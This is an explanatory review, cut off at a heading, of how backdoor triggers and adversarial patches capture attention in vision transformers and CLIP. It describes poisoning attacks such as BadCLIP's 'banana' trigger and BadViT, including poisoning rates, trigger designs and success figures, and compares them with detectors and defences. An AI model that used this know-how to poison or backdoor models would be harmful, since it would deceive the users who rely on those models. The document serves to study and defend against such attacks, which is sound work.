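# Attention hijacking by visual triggers in vision transformers and CLIP

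## How does a vision transformer distribute attention, and what is a visual trigger?

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and exchanges information between them through a computation called attention. A visual trigger is a small patch or faint pattern that makes the model give an output someone chose in advance. Research published in 2026 reports that a working trigger causes attention hijacking, in which the trigger takes most of the model's attention and the rest of the picture hardly affects the output.

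*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a poisoned copy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 object categories. The model named the right category for 61.39 percent of the unaltered photographs. Adding a square of 32 by 32 pixels at the centre, which covers about 2 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image, made the model label 99.99 percent of the photographs "banana".

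The attack itself comes from an earlier paper, *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which trained CLIP further on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which carried the trigger and a caption about bananas. In the paper's own tests, which used a smaller square of 16 by 16 pixels, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 59.69 to 58.60 percent, so a user who checked the model on normal pictures would have had little reason to suspect anything.

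### From pixels to attention weights

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which processes image patches the way a language model processes words. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into squares of side P gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also places a class token, which corresponds to no patch, at the front of the sequence. Information from the other tokens is combined into the class token as it passes through the model, and its final state represents the whole image.

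Every token then produces three vectors through three further linear maps: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, including its own. It divides these scores by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The shares are the attention weights. The token's new information is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for text:

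softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The weights in a row add up to 1, so when one patch gains weight, the others together lose the same amount. If the class token spread its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, each would get about half a percent.

The attention weight determines how much of a value vector a token takes in, but does not affect what the vector contains. A patch with a large weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing. So even within a single step of the model, a high attention weight does not guarantee a strong effect on the result.

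The model runs this computation many times. ViT-Base, a version described by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. Each layer combines its heads' outputs and adds the result to what each token already held. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a token keeps much of its earlier content even when it attends to other tokens. A small network then processes each token separately before the next layer begins.

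One image therefore yields 144 attention matrices, each with 197 by 197 weights. Showing "the attention map" of a picture requires choosing a layer and a head, or a way of combining them, and the choice matters because heads behave differently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attended to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others in those layers attended mainly to nearby patches. The average distance between a patch and the patches it attended to grew with depth.

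The banana model uses a coarser grid. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, identifies the model's image encoder as ViT-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. An exactly centred trigger of that size fills only the middle patch. In a model with 16-pixel patches, the same trigger would fill four of 196 patches.

### How CLIP arrives at "banana"

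Unlike a classical image classifier, CLIP has no fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding, in a space shared by images and text. In every batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it between that image and all the other captions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equals 1 when their directions are identical.

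To classify a photograph, the user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a banana", encodes all the sentences, and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet this way, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

The two encoders interact only in this last comparison. The image encoder never receives the text, so its attention weights for a given photograph are the same whichever labels the user supplies. When the poisoned model outputs "banana", the trigger has moved the image's embedding near the text embedding for bananas, so the comparison selects that label.

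### Backdoors, adversarial patches and two kinds of trigger

The banana trigger activates a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the trigger is in the input. An adversarial patch can look much the same in an image, but it works on a model that nobody has poisoned, because its maker computes a pattern that exploits what the model learned in normal training. Liang and colleagues distinguish backdoors, which enter through the training data, from adversarial examples, which act only when the model is in use.

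An adversarial patch that captures attention in an unpoisoned model exploits a weakness the model already had, but a trigger may capture attention in a poisoned model because the poisoning taught the model to respond that way. Liang and colleagues optimised their trigger against the clean CLIP model to resemble a banana in embedding space before they poisoned the model with it, so their results mix the two effects to an unknown degree.

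Triggers also differ in how much of the image they cover. A patch trigger occupies a small area. A simple example, used in two of the attacks tested in *BackdoorIDS*, is a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 by 32 image. A blended trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The main example in this literature is BadVision, an attack on the image encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. Its trigger covers all 336 by 336 pixels and makes the model describe an aeroplane. Both kinds can be very effective. In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, an early patch attack called BadNet succeeded on 96.34 percent of triggered images and an early blended attack on 97.69 percent, before any defence was applied.

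Attention weights are harder to interpret for blended triggers than for patch triggers because each weight applies to an entire patch. If the trigger fills a patch, a large weight on that patch is a large weight on the trigger. A blended trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, so every patch contains both trigger and photograph, and the weights cannot show which of the two the model was responding to.

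Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen output. When the model produces a caption instead of a label, *BackdoorIDS* (Huang et al.) counts a success if the target concept appears in the text. Papers usually also report accuracy on clean images, because people would soon notice a backdoor that ruined the model.

Two other figures measure how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the percentage of triggered images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the percentage of clean images that it flags by mistake. A false positive rate that looks small can still mean many false alarms. In the ImageNet tests of both 2026 papers, 2,500 images carry the trigger and 47,500 do not, so a false positive rate of 10 percent would mean 4,750 false alarms, nearly twice the number of triggered images. A triggered image also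 counts as a positive whether or not the trigger worked. For an attack called Drupe, which has a success rate of 83.05 percent, about one in six triggered images does not produce the target.

### Four ways to ask which region mattered

The most direct method is to read the raw attention weights, usually the row that holds the class token's weights on the patches. This requires no extra computation, because the model already calculates them. However, after a few layers, the token that began as the top-left patch also carries information from many other patches, so a weight on it in layer 10 no longer measures attention to the top-left corner of the image alone.

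Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by tracing the weights back to the input. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average the attention heads in each layer to get one matrix W per layer, then replace it with 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each token's own content forward. Multiplying these matrices across all the layers gives every input patch a share in each final-layer token. Suppose the class token puts 0.6 of its attention on patch A in the second layer, and patch A puts 0.8 of its attention on patch B in the first. Both weights are halved, so this route adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to patch B's share in the class token. Patch B's total share is the sum over all such routes.

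Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared those changes with the attention scores. In the last of six layers, the rank correlation with the measured effect was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and both correlations were low (0.09 and 0.13). Rollout can therefore be a large improvement over raw weights, but not on every model, and both tests used text.

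Rollout is also an approximation because it leaves out the value vectors and the small networks between the attention steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout's output as a summary of how attention passes information on, not as the exact path of the model's internal states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which class scores highest. A rollout map therefore cannot separate the patches that raised the score for "banana" from those that lowered it.

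Gradient-weighted rollout addresses that last problem. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, pick an output, such as the score for one class, and compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight. The gradient measures how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, drop the negative products, and average over the heads to get a matrix Ā for each layer. Starting from the identity matrix, R = I, they update R at each layer by R ← R + ĀR. The class token's row in the final R is the map. A patch with a large attention weight can still come out dark if the chosen score barely depends on that weight. However, the gradient only describes very small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the patch were removed. Later variants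 include *GMAR* (2025), which uses gradients to decide how much each head should count.

The fourth method, occlusion, measures how far the class probability or the embedding moves when the experimenter covers a region of the image and runs the model again. It doesn't use the attention weights. Blanking out words is the same test for text. Occlusion is the only one of the four methods that changes the image, so it gives the best evidence of what the output depends on, and *BackdoorIDS* builds a detector on it. However, covering 196 patches one at a time takes 196 extra runs, and the grey or black square used as a cover can itself affect the output.

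### Two meanings of "attention", and two claims

Papers on triggers use the word "attention" for more than one of these quantities. *DetectViT* uses it strictly, for the softmax weights from the class token to the patches in each head and layer. *BackdoorIDS* uses it more loosely. It also applies the word to ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, convolutional networks that have no attention weights, and does not state which method produced its attention maps. For these networks, the word can only mean that some part of the image strongly affects the output. It is safer to call the softmax weights "attention" and the effect on the output "influence". Researchers have long disputed how well attention tracks influence.

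*BackdoorIDS* claims that an active trigger hijacks attention, so that nearly all of it goes to trigger features and the ordinary content contributes almost nothing to the embedding. Its second claim, restoration, is that once enough of the trigger is covered, attention returns to the ordinary content and the embedding changes abruptly. In *DetectViT*, Huang and colleagues refine the first claim, reporting that hijacking is complete for conspicuous patch triggers, where almost all heads converge on the same spot, and partial for blended triggers, where some heads are affected much more than others.

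Each claim combines a statement about attention with a statement about influence, and either could be true without the other. A trigger might steer the output through unusual value vectors while its attention weights stay modest. It might also draw large attention weights that the later layers hardly use. If the embedding changes sharply when the trigger is removed, the trigger had influence. Separate measurements are needed to show whether the attention weights also changed and whether that change caused the shift in the embedding.

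## Why can one small patch draw attention from the whole image?

The softmax function turns modest differences in score into very large differences in attention. Take a ViT with 196 patches and ignore the class token's attention to itself. Suppose that, for some query, 195 of the patches have keys with exactly the same score. The scaled score of the one remaining key (its dot product with the query, divided by √d) is higher by D. That key's attention weight is then

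e^D / (e^D + 195)

When the patch's lead D is 0, it gets an even share of the attention, about 0.5 percent. Its share rises to about 9 percent at D = 3, 50 percent at D = 5.3, and 99 percent at D = 9.9. The patch needs a smaller lead on a coarser grid. With 49 patches, as in the banana model, D = 3.9 is enough for 50 percent.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) gives the example of scores 760, 752 and 750, which produce the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. The score of 760 is only about 1 percent above the next one, but it gets 99.96 percent of the attention. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a lemma that if the k highest-scoring keys are ahead of the other m by at least Δ, those m keys together receive at most (m/k)e^−Δ of the attention. One key that is at least 9.9 ahead of 195 others therefore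 leaves them less than 1 percent in total, whether or not their scores are equal.

The explanation so far covers a single query, but each head has 197. To draw attention from the whole image, a patch needs a key that scores highest for most of those queries.

### How one key can score highest for nearly every query

The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén et al., 2026) separates the effects of the two lengths. Lengthening a query multiplies all its scores by the same factor, which sharpens its attention but doesn't change the ranking of the keys. Lengthening a key raises its score with every query that points in roughly the same direction, so a single key can "steal attention globally".

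In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) plotted the queries and keys of trained models and found that the queries lie close together, the keys lie close together, and the two groups are far apart. All the queries are therefore in nearly the same direction from the keys, so moving one key toward them raises its score for almost all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key toward some queries would move it away from others. The plots for ViTs come from heads in which attention changed a lot, so they show that this geometry occurs but not how common it is.

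A second lemma in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* covers clustered queries. If a query lies within a distance ρ of some point, and the gap below the query's top k keys is larger than 2ρ times the longest key's length divided by √d, then the query and the point have the same top k keys. All the queries around that point that meet this condition therefore share their top k keys. The required gap is smaller when the cluster is tighter.

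Lovisotto and colleagues then simulated an attention layer to find what makes such a takeover easy. They drew the token features from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, then multiplied them by −w to get the queries and by w to get the keys, which places the two groups on opposite sides of zero. The simulated attacker could change only one token, by at most ε in each feature, and succeeded if at least 95 percent of the queries gave that token's key an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The smallest ε that worked was lower when the projection weights (w) were larger, when there were more dimensions (d), and when the inputs were less centred (μ further from zero).

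The reason follows from the set-up. Shifting the token by −ε in every feature moves its key by −wε in every dimension. Each query is −w times the features of its own token, and those features add up to about dμ. The scaled score of the altered key therefore rises by about

w² · ε · μ · √d

With w = 1, μ = 1 and d = 64, a shift of ε = 1 adds about 8 to the score. Doubling w raises this increase to about 32.

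Uncentred inputs also make the scores for different queries move in the same direction. The rise in score varies across queries with a standard deviation of about w²ε, whatever the value of μ. If μ is zero, the average rise is also zero, so the shift raises the score for about half of the queries and lowers it for the rest. If μ is 1 and d is 64, the average rise is eight standard deviations, so the score rises for practically every query.

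### Do trained models meet these conditions?

Transformers have many dimensions by design, and Lovisotto and colleagues argue that the inputs to attention are usually off-centre. The normalisation step before attention adds a learned shift, and many implementations also add separate constants to the queries and the keys.

The researchers measured the largest singular value of the matrix that combines the query and key projections. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so it limits how strongly a change in one token can change an attention score. In a randomly initialised model the size of ViT-Base (ViT-B), it was about 0.8 in the first five layers. In the trained ViT-B, it was 61 in the first layer and fell to 4.8 by the sixth. DeiT-B has the same architecture but a different training recipe, and its values ran from 175 down to 29 over the same layers.

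Large singular values make concentrated attention possible but don't guarantee it. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound on attention entropy. This entropy is high when a query spreads its attention evenly and zero when one key gets all of it. For T tokens, the lowest possible entropy shrinks roughly like Tσe^−σ once σ is large, where σ is the largest singular value multiplied by a factor for the size of the inputs. Some inputs and weights reach this minimum, but the entropy for ordinary photographs may stay well above it.

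Some experimental evidence also suggests that the geometry of the keys causes sharp attention. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the spread of the keys during training, using five random seeds. Shrinking the spread sharpened attention, and holding it at its initial level made attention softer. Among pretrained models, the pattern did not hold in every model family, and it faded over a full training run.

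Attention can also collapse onto a few patches without any attacker. Lee, Kim and Heo (2024), in *Activating Self-Attention for Multi-Scene Absolute Pose Regression*, studied a transformer that works out a camera's position from a photograph. Its queries and keys lay in separate regions, except for a few keys that lay among the queries and drew attention from all of them. Removing self-attention from the encoder changed the average outdoor position error from 1.28 to 1.21 metres and the orientation error from 2.73 to 2.84 degrees. In this model, then, the attention concentrated on a few keys made almost no difference to the output. Ordinary ViTs also often give large weights to patches of plain background, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls attention sinks.

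Training can produce a dominant key if the data contain an easy shortcut. Govindarajan and colleagues built a small task in which the model had to find one special vector in a sequence and read an answer from it. A reliable cue marked the vector in every example, and about half of the training examples also marked it with an easier cue. In one common failure, the keys that carried the easier cue kept getting longer during training. The model then attended only to that cue, and its test accuracy stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. A similar process might operate in poisoned models, since a backdoor trigger is also an easy cue in a minority of the training data, but this experiment did not include a backdoor trigger.

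### The patch can also act through its value vector

An attacker can raise a patch's attention weight or change the value vector that the weight multiplies. Lovisotto and colleagues compared these two routes by splitting the gradient of an attention layer into two parts, one for how a small change in the input affects the output through the attention weights and one for how it does so through the values. In the first six layers of the ViT and DeiT models, the attention part was typically about 20 times smaller. A method that computes a patch by following the gradient will therefore work mainly on the values and treat the attention weights almost as constants. The researchers think this is probably why earlier studies overestimated how robust these models are.

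The softmax function explains the imbalance. If a patch has attention weight a, a small change in its score changes the weight in proportion to a(1 − a). This factor is about 0.005 for a patch with half a percent of the attention, 0.25 for a patch with half, and about 0.01 for a patch with 99 percent. The gradient is therefore small when a patch has almost none or nearly all of the attention, and much larger in between.

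The factor of 20 thus applies to small changes to an ordinary image, and doesn't necessarily hold once a patch has changed the scores by a lot. It also applies mostly to the earlier layers. When Lovisotto and colleagues measured all 12 layers, averaging over 100 images, the attention part was only two to four times smaller in the last layer (a ratio of 0.25 for ViT-B and 0.47 for the smaller ViT-S).

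### How much does drawing attention add?

To test this, Lovisotto and colleagues made two kinds of adversarial patch for the same unpoisoned models. One was designed only to cause a wrong label, and the other also to draw the class token's attention to the patch. Each patch sat in the top left corner and covered exactly one of the patches into which the model divides the image. It measured 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5 percent of a 224 by 224 image and 0.17 percent of a 384 by 384 image. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

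| Model | No patch | Patch aimed at error | Patch aimed at error and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |

On ViT-B, the patch designed only to cause errors had already removed 82 of the 85 points. That patch may have drawn attention as a side effect, so this doesn't prove that values alone did the damage, but it shows that deliberately drawing attention wasn't necessary. Adding the attention aim helped more when the basic attack was weaker. With a less effective search method, it lowered accuracy from 13.5 percent to 2.6 percent. On DeiT-B with larger images, it made a difference of 11 photographs in 1,000.

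The results also suggest that singular values are not a reliable guide to how easily a model can be hijacked. DeiT-B's are several times larger than ViT-B's, which in the simulation would make DeiT-B easier to hijack, but it was more robust.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found an equally small benefit. Its attack also changes a single patch and is designed to increase the attention that patch receives from the others. DeiT-B still classified 22.12 percent of 2,500 ImageNet photographs correctly when the attack was optimized only to cause errors, and 18.95 percent when it was also optimized to raise attention. Choosing the patch that already received the most attention, instead of a random one, lowered accuracy by 2.64 points.

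Lovisotto and colleagues also tried to force one particular label, which is closer to what a backdoor does. Adding the aim of drawing attention to the patch hardly helped. The success rate on ViT-B rose only from 42.7 to 43.6 percent, and on the larger images it fell from 23.8 to 22.4 percent. The researchers suggest that the two aims may need a different balance when forcing a particular label. Another possible reason is that attention only controls how much of the patch's content is passed on. That may be enough to keep the model from recognizing a dog, but to make it answer "banana", the content itself has to favor that label.

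Lovisotto and colleagues note that, in their DeiT-B examples, some patches caused a wrong label but only slightly changed the last layer's attention map. A patch can act on attention in any layer, so someone who looked only at that map would have missed these attacks.

### A detector attacked through attention alone

The clearest evidence that captured attention can do harm comes from DETR, a model that finds and labels objects in a picture. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of tokens, which a transformer processes. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64 percent of the image, near the top left corner. In one test, they designed the patch only to draw attention in the first transformer layer, regardless of the detector's output.

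The tests used 100 photographs and measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects correctly, leaving out detections that lay mostly under the patch. The version of DETR built on ResNet101 scored 54.41 without a patch. A patch designed directly to make the detector miss objects reduced the score to 31.76, and a patch designed only to draw attention reduced it to 2.05. The difference was much smaller on the ResNet50 version, which scored 34.91 with the direct patch and 29.52 with the attention patch. When the patches were 48 by 48 pixels, that version scored about 42 with either one, and on a higher-resolution ResNet50 version the attention patch was less effective than the direct one. So drawing attention can be enough to make a detector fail, but how well it works depends a lot on the model.

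The researchers also traced nearly all of the attention patch's effect to one token out of at least 625. They ran the ResNet101 version on the image with the patch, but replaced the targeted token with the same token from the clean image before it entered the transformer. The score recovered from 2.05 to 50.71. The same replacement barely helped against the patch designed to cause missed objects, where the score rose from 31.76 to 33.35. Because the replacement restored both the token's key and its value, it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the weight on the token and how much from the content.

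### Are vision transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks?

If attention is the weak point, a model without attention should resist small patches better. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels through small filters, are the natural comparison, but most published models differ in training as well as architecture. To remove the training difference, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained two ResNets with exactly the same recipe as two DeiT models. The main pair was also close in size and accuracy. ResNet50 has 25 million parameters and 78.79 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and DeiT-small has 22 million and 79.85 percent.

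They altered patches in two ways. For natural corruption, they applied 15 common kinds of image damage, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches. For adversarial patches, they computed patterns for the particular image and model. The fooling rate is the percentage of images, among those both models had classified correctly, that a model got wrong after the patches were altered.

| Altered patches, out of 196 | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
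|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2 | 100 |

DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet to damaged patches but less robust to adversarial ones, and the smaller pair of models showed the same pattern. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their rollout maps, DeiT gave little attention to damaged patches and a lot to adversarial ones. The maps for ResNet hardly changed in either case.

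They also mapped the fooling rate for every position of the adversarial patch. A patch near the centre worked best on the ResNets, even when the photograph's main object was in a corner. Position made little difference on the DeiT models, even when the object was in the centre. This fits a mechanism in which every token can attend to every other token, however far away. Lovisotto and colleagues saw the same contrast when they moved the patch from the corner to the centre, which cut ResNet50's accuracy from 49.0 to 31.1 percent, while ViT-B's accuracy was close to zero in both places.

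Alignment with the grid mattered more than position. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-tiny on only about 2.5 percent of images. When they moved it by 16 pixels, so that it exactly filled the neighbouring patch, the rate was about 29 percent. A pattern that fills one patch controls one whole token, and shifting it by a single pixel spreads it over two. Gu and colleagues describe the aligned patches as still highly effective, but this overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the rate fell from 61.5 percent in the original position to about 8 percent after a 16-pixel move.

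The patches were also specific to their images. Patches made for DeiT-small succeeded 2.1 percent of the time when used on a different photograph, while the banana trigger works on almost every photograph.

Some comparisons find ViTs as robust as convolutional networks, or more so. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-small weaker than ResNet50 when the attack could change a whole patch freely, with accuracies of 6.25 and 24.00 percent. When they limited each pixel to a change of 8 steps out of 255, DeiT-small did better, with 66.83 percent against 51.16 percent for ResNet50. Gu and colleagues used the same limit and still found DeiT-small slightly easier to fool, at 4.1 against 2.9 percent. Training may explain the disagreement, because Fu and colleagues used the standard published ResNets and Gu and colleagues used ResNets trained like DeiT. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025)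 summarises another matched comparison, by Bai and colleagues (2021), which found the two architectures equally robust, including against patches made of textures. The vulnerability of ViTs is thus best documented for strong changes concentrated in one patch and computed for that patch.

### How complete was the capture?

Gu and colleagues measured how much of the input gradient, the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, fell inside the adversarial patch. Unlike attention weights, this gradient exists for both vision transformers and ResNets. The patch covered 0.51 percent of the image. On DeiT-small, it held 1.98 percent of the total gradient for the correct class and 2.21 percent for the class the model wrongly chose, about four times its share of the image area. On ResNet50, the figures were 0.42 and 0.55 percent, roughly in proportion to its area.

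By this measure, the patch captured some attention but far from all of it, because about 98 percent of the gradient lay outside the patch. Gu and colleagues write that DeiT's main attention in these gradient maps was still on the object. Later in the paper, though, they derive their defence from the statement that the attention weight on the attacked patch is close to 1 and all the others are close to 0, without giving measured weights to support it. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) likewise describes the effect of an adversarial patch as "attention hijack" and explains it through higher weights on the patch's token, but doesn't quantify the increase.

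The two statements could both be true of the same image. When a patch already has 99 percent of the attention (a = 0.99), a(1 − a) is small, so little gradient passes through that attention weight. A gradient share of 2 percent therefore doesn't rule out a much larger attention share in some heads. Settling the question would require the attention weights for each head and layer.

### What happens when attention cannot concentrate?

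Gu and colleagues tested their explanation by smoothing attention, which means dividing every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax to make attention flatter. In the example with 196 patches, a lead of 9.9 gives one patch 99 percent of the attention. With T = 2, the lead shrinks to 4.95 and the share to 42 percent. At several temperatures, smoothing made the ViT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images.

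Smoothing the attention gives better evidence than an attention map because it shows how the output changes when the attention does. But smoothing flattens the attention to every patch in every head, so the benefit may not come only from the lower weight on the adversarial patch.

Results from other architectures also suggest that attention causes the vulnerability. Swin, a transformer in which patches attend only to others in the same local window, was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and smoothing hardly helped it. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches like a ViT but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled its base version on 31.36 percent of images, close to the figure for ResNet50. Cutting an image into patches is therefore not enough to explain the vulnerability. These models also differ from a ViT in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that attention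 is the cause.

A more recent paper, *PatchGuard* (2025), reports a result that agrees with the smoothing experiment. It sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in the last layer of a ViT-Base. Adversarial attacks were less effective on the groups whose attention was more spread out. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a change in the input does more damage when attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

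Changes to the attention formula could have a similar effect. Govindarajan and colleagues report that researchers who scaled up ViTs began to normalise queries and keys to a standard length, because the scores in very large models grew until training became unstable. In the simplest version, queries and keys have length 1 and a learned number g multiplies their dot product. Every score then lies between −g and g, so two scores can differ by at most 2g. For one patch out of 196 to get 99 percent of the attention, g must be at least about 5. Training can produce a g that large, so normalisation doesn't rule out capture, but a key can no longer get a higher score by being longer.

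QUEST, the formula that Govindarajan and colleagues propose, normalises only the keys, so attention can still be sharp or soft for each query. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small ViT from 72.6 to 73.4 percent, and they report that it also improved robustness to adversarial attacks. One of their examples shows how concentrated attention can cause an error without an attack. In a photograph of several macaws, a standard ViT relied on a few of the birds and got the species wrong when noise covered that part of the picture. The QUEST model relied on the birds more evenly and still identified the species correctly.

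### Does this hold for CLIP and other newer encoders?

Recent work confirms that newer encoders are vulnerable but provides less evidence about attention capture. *Vision Transformers* (2025) lists earlier attacks in which a small printable patch misled ViTs from many viewing angles, and in which a single patch disrupted every task that relied on the same CLIP encoder.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compares the two routes most directly. It added faint noise to the whole image rather than to a patch. One version of the noise was designed only to push the attention between patches in the last layer away from its usual pattern, and another only to move the embedding. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs fell to 1.0 percent with the attention noise and 0.1 percent with the embedding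 noise. On ordinary ViT-B/16 classifiers, with weaker noise, the attention noise succeeded on 86.4 percent of images and the embedding noise on 97.9 percent.

The order reversed for tasks that depend on where things are. Silva and colleagues tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, on dividing a picture into labelled regions. Overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.420 to 0.008 with attention noise and to 0.026 with embedding noise. Attention noise also did more harm to depth estimation and captioning. A class label depends on a summary of the image, which an attacker can change without rearranging how patches attend to one another. This fits the earlier finding that a patch attack aimed at one particular label gains little from also targeting attention.

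Silva and colleagues' attack scattered attention instead of concentrating it in one place. Its attention objective also left out the class token, whose row of attention weights matters most for hijacking in a classifier. The noise could change the value vectors as well as the attention. The results therefore show that CLIP's output gets worse when its attention is disturbed, but not whether one patch can draw most of that attention.

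## What do attention maps show when a poisoned model sees its trigger?

Most of the attention measurements so far come from adversarial patches on unpoisoned models, and backdoors could behave differently.

In *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023), Yuan, Zhou and colleagues compared backdoors in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They trained published DeiT and ResNet models for one more pass over ImageNet, with a trigger on 10 percent of the images. One trigger was a white square of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one DeiT patch. They also tried moving the square 8 pixels right and down, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches. For a blended trigger, they laid a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, at 2 or 4 percent strength in training and 20 percent in testing. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

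| Model | Aligned square | Misaligned square | Blend, 2 percent | Blend, 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.53 | 92.43 | 94.83 | 99.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08 | 94.58 | 94.73 | 99.89 |
| DeiT-T (tiny) | 96.29 | 91.07 | 21.21 | 91.48 |
| DeiT-S (small) | 96.30 | 94.04 | 21.64 | 94.81 |

Moving the square off the grid lowered the success rate by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 points on DeiT-S, but slightly raised it on both ResNets. This effect is much weaker than the one Gu and colleagues found for adversarial patches, which became nearly useless when shifted by one pixel. The difference is probably because the training images contained the square in its shifted position, so the models could learn it there.

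Yuan and colleagues conclude that vision transformers resist blended triggers better than convolutional networks do, but the gap is large only for the weaker blend. Raising the blend strength in training from 2 to 4 percent increased the attack success rate on both DeiT models from about 21 percent to more than 91 percent.

Yuan and colleagues averaged the attention maps over all the layers of DeiT-T and found that the aligned square significantly raised attention on its patch. They write that the misaligned square and the blended picture "cannot effectively change the model's attention". Yet on the same model, the misaligned square succeeded on 91.1 percent of images and the stronger blend on 91.5 percent. Taken at face value, this means that a backdoor can determine the output while the attention map looks almost normal.

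### Which model produced the maps?

The paper doesn't say whether the DeiT-T behind these maps was poisoned. If each map came from a model poisoned with that map's trigger, the maps are good evidence that a backdoor can work without capturing much attention. If they all came from the original DeiT-T, they show only how an ordinary model responds to a white square or a faint cartoon, not what the poisoning changed.

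Averaging over layers also dilutes local effects. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 196 patches, a patch that got 60 percent of the attention in one head and half a percent in each of the other 143 would average 0.9 percent, less than twice an even share. The dilution is weaker in DeiT-T, which has fewer heads, but a trigger that drew attention in only a few heads could still be hard to see in the averaged map.

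Yuan and colleagues then built their own attack, BadViT, around a trigger optimised to draw attention in every layer. The attack succeeded on 100 percent of images in all six models in their main test. Before poisoning, the same models gave the attacker's label for at most 0.02 percent of images. So the models had to learn from the poisoned data to connect the attention-drawing pattern with that label.

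The optimised trigger made the connection easier to learn. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned only 1 percent of the training images, the white square had a success rate of 0.02 percent on DeiT-T, while the optimised trigger reached 100 percent. Attention is one plausible explanation for the difference. Another is that an optimised pattern is more distinctive than a white square, which can also occur in ordinary photographs.

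### Comparing the heads with one another

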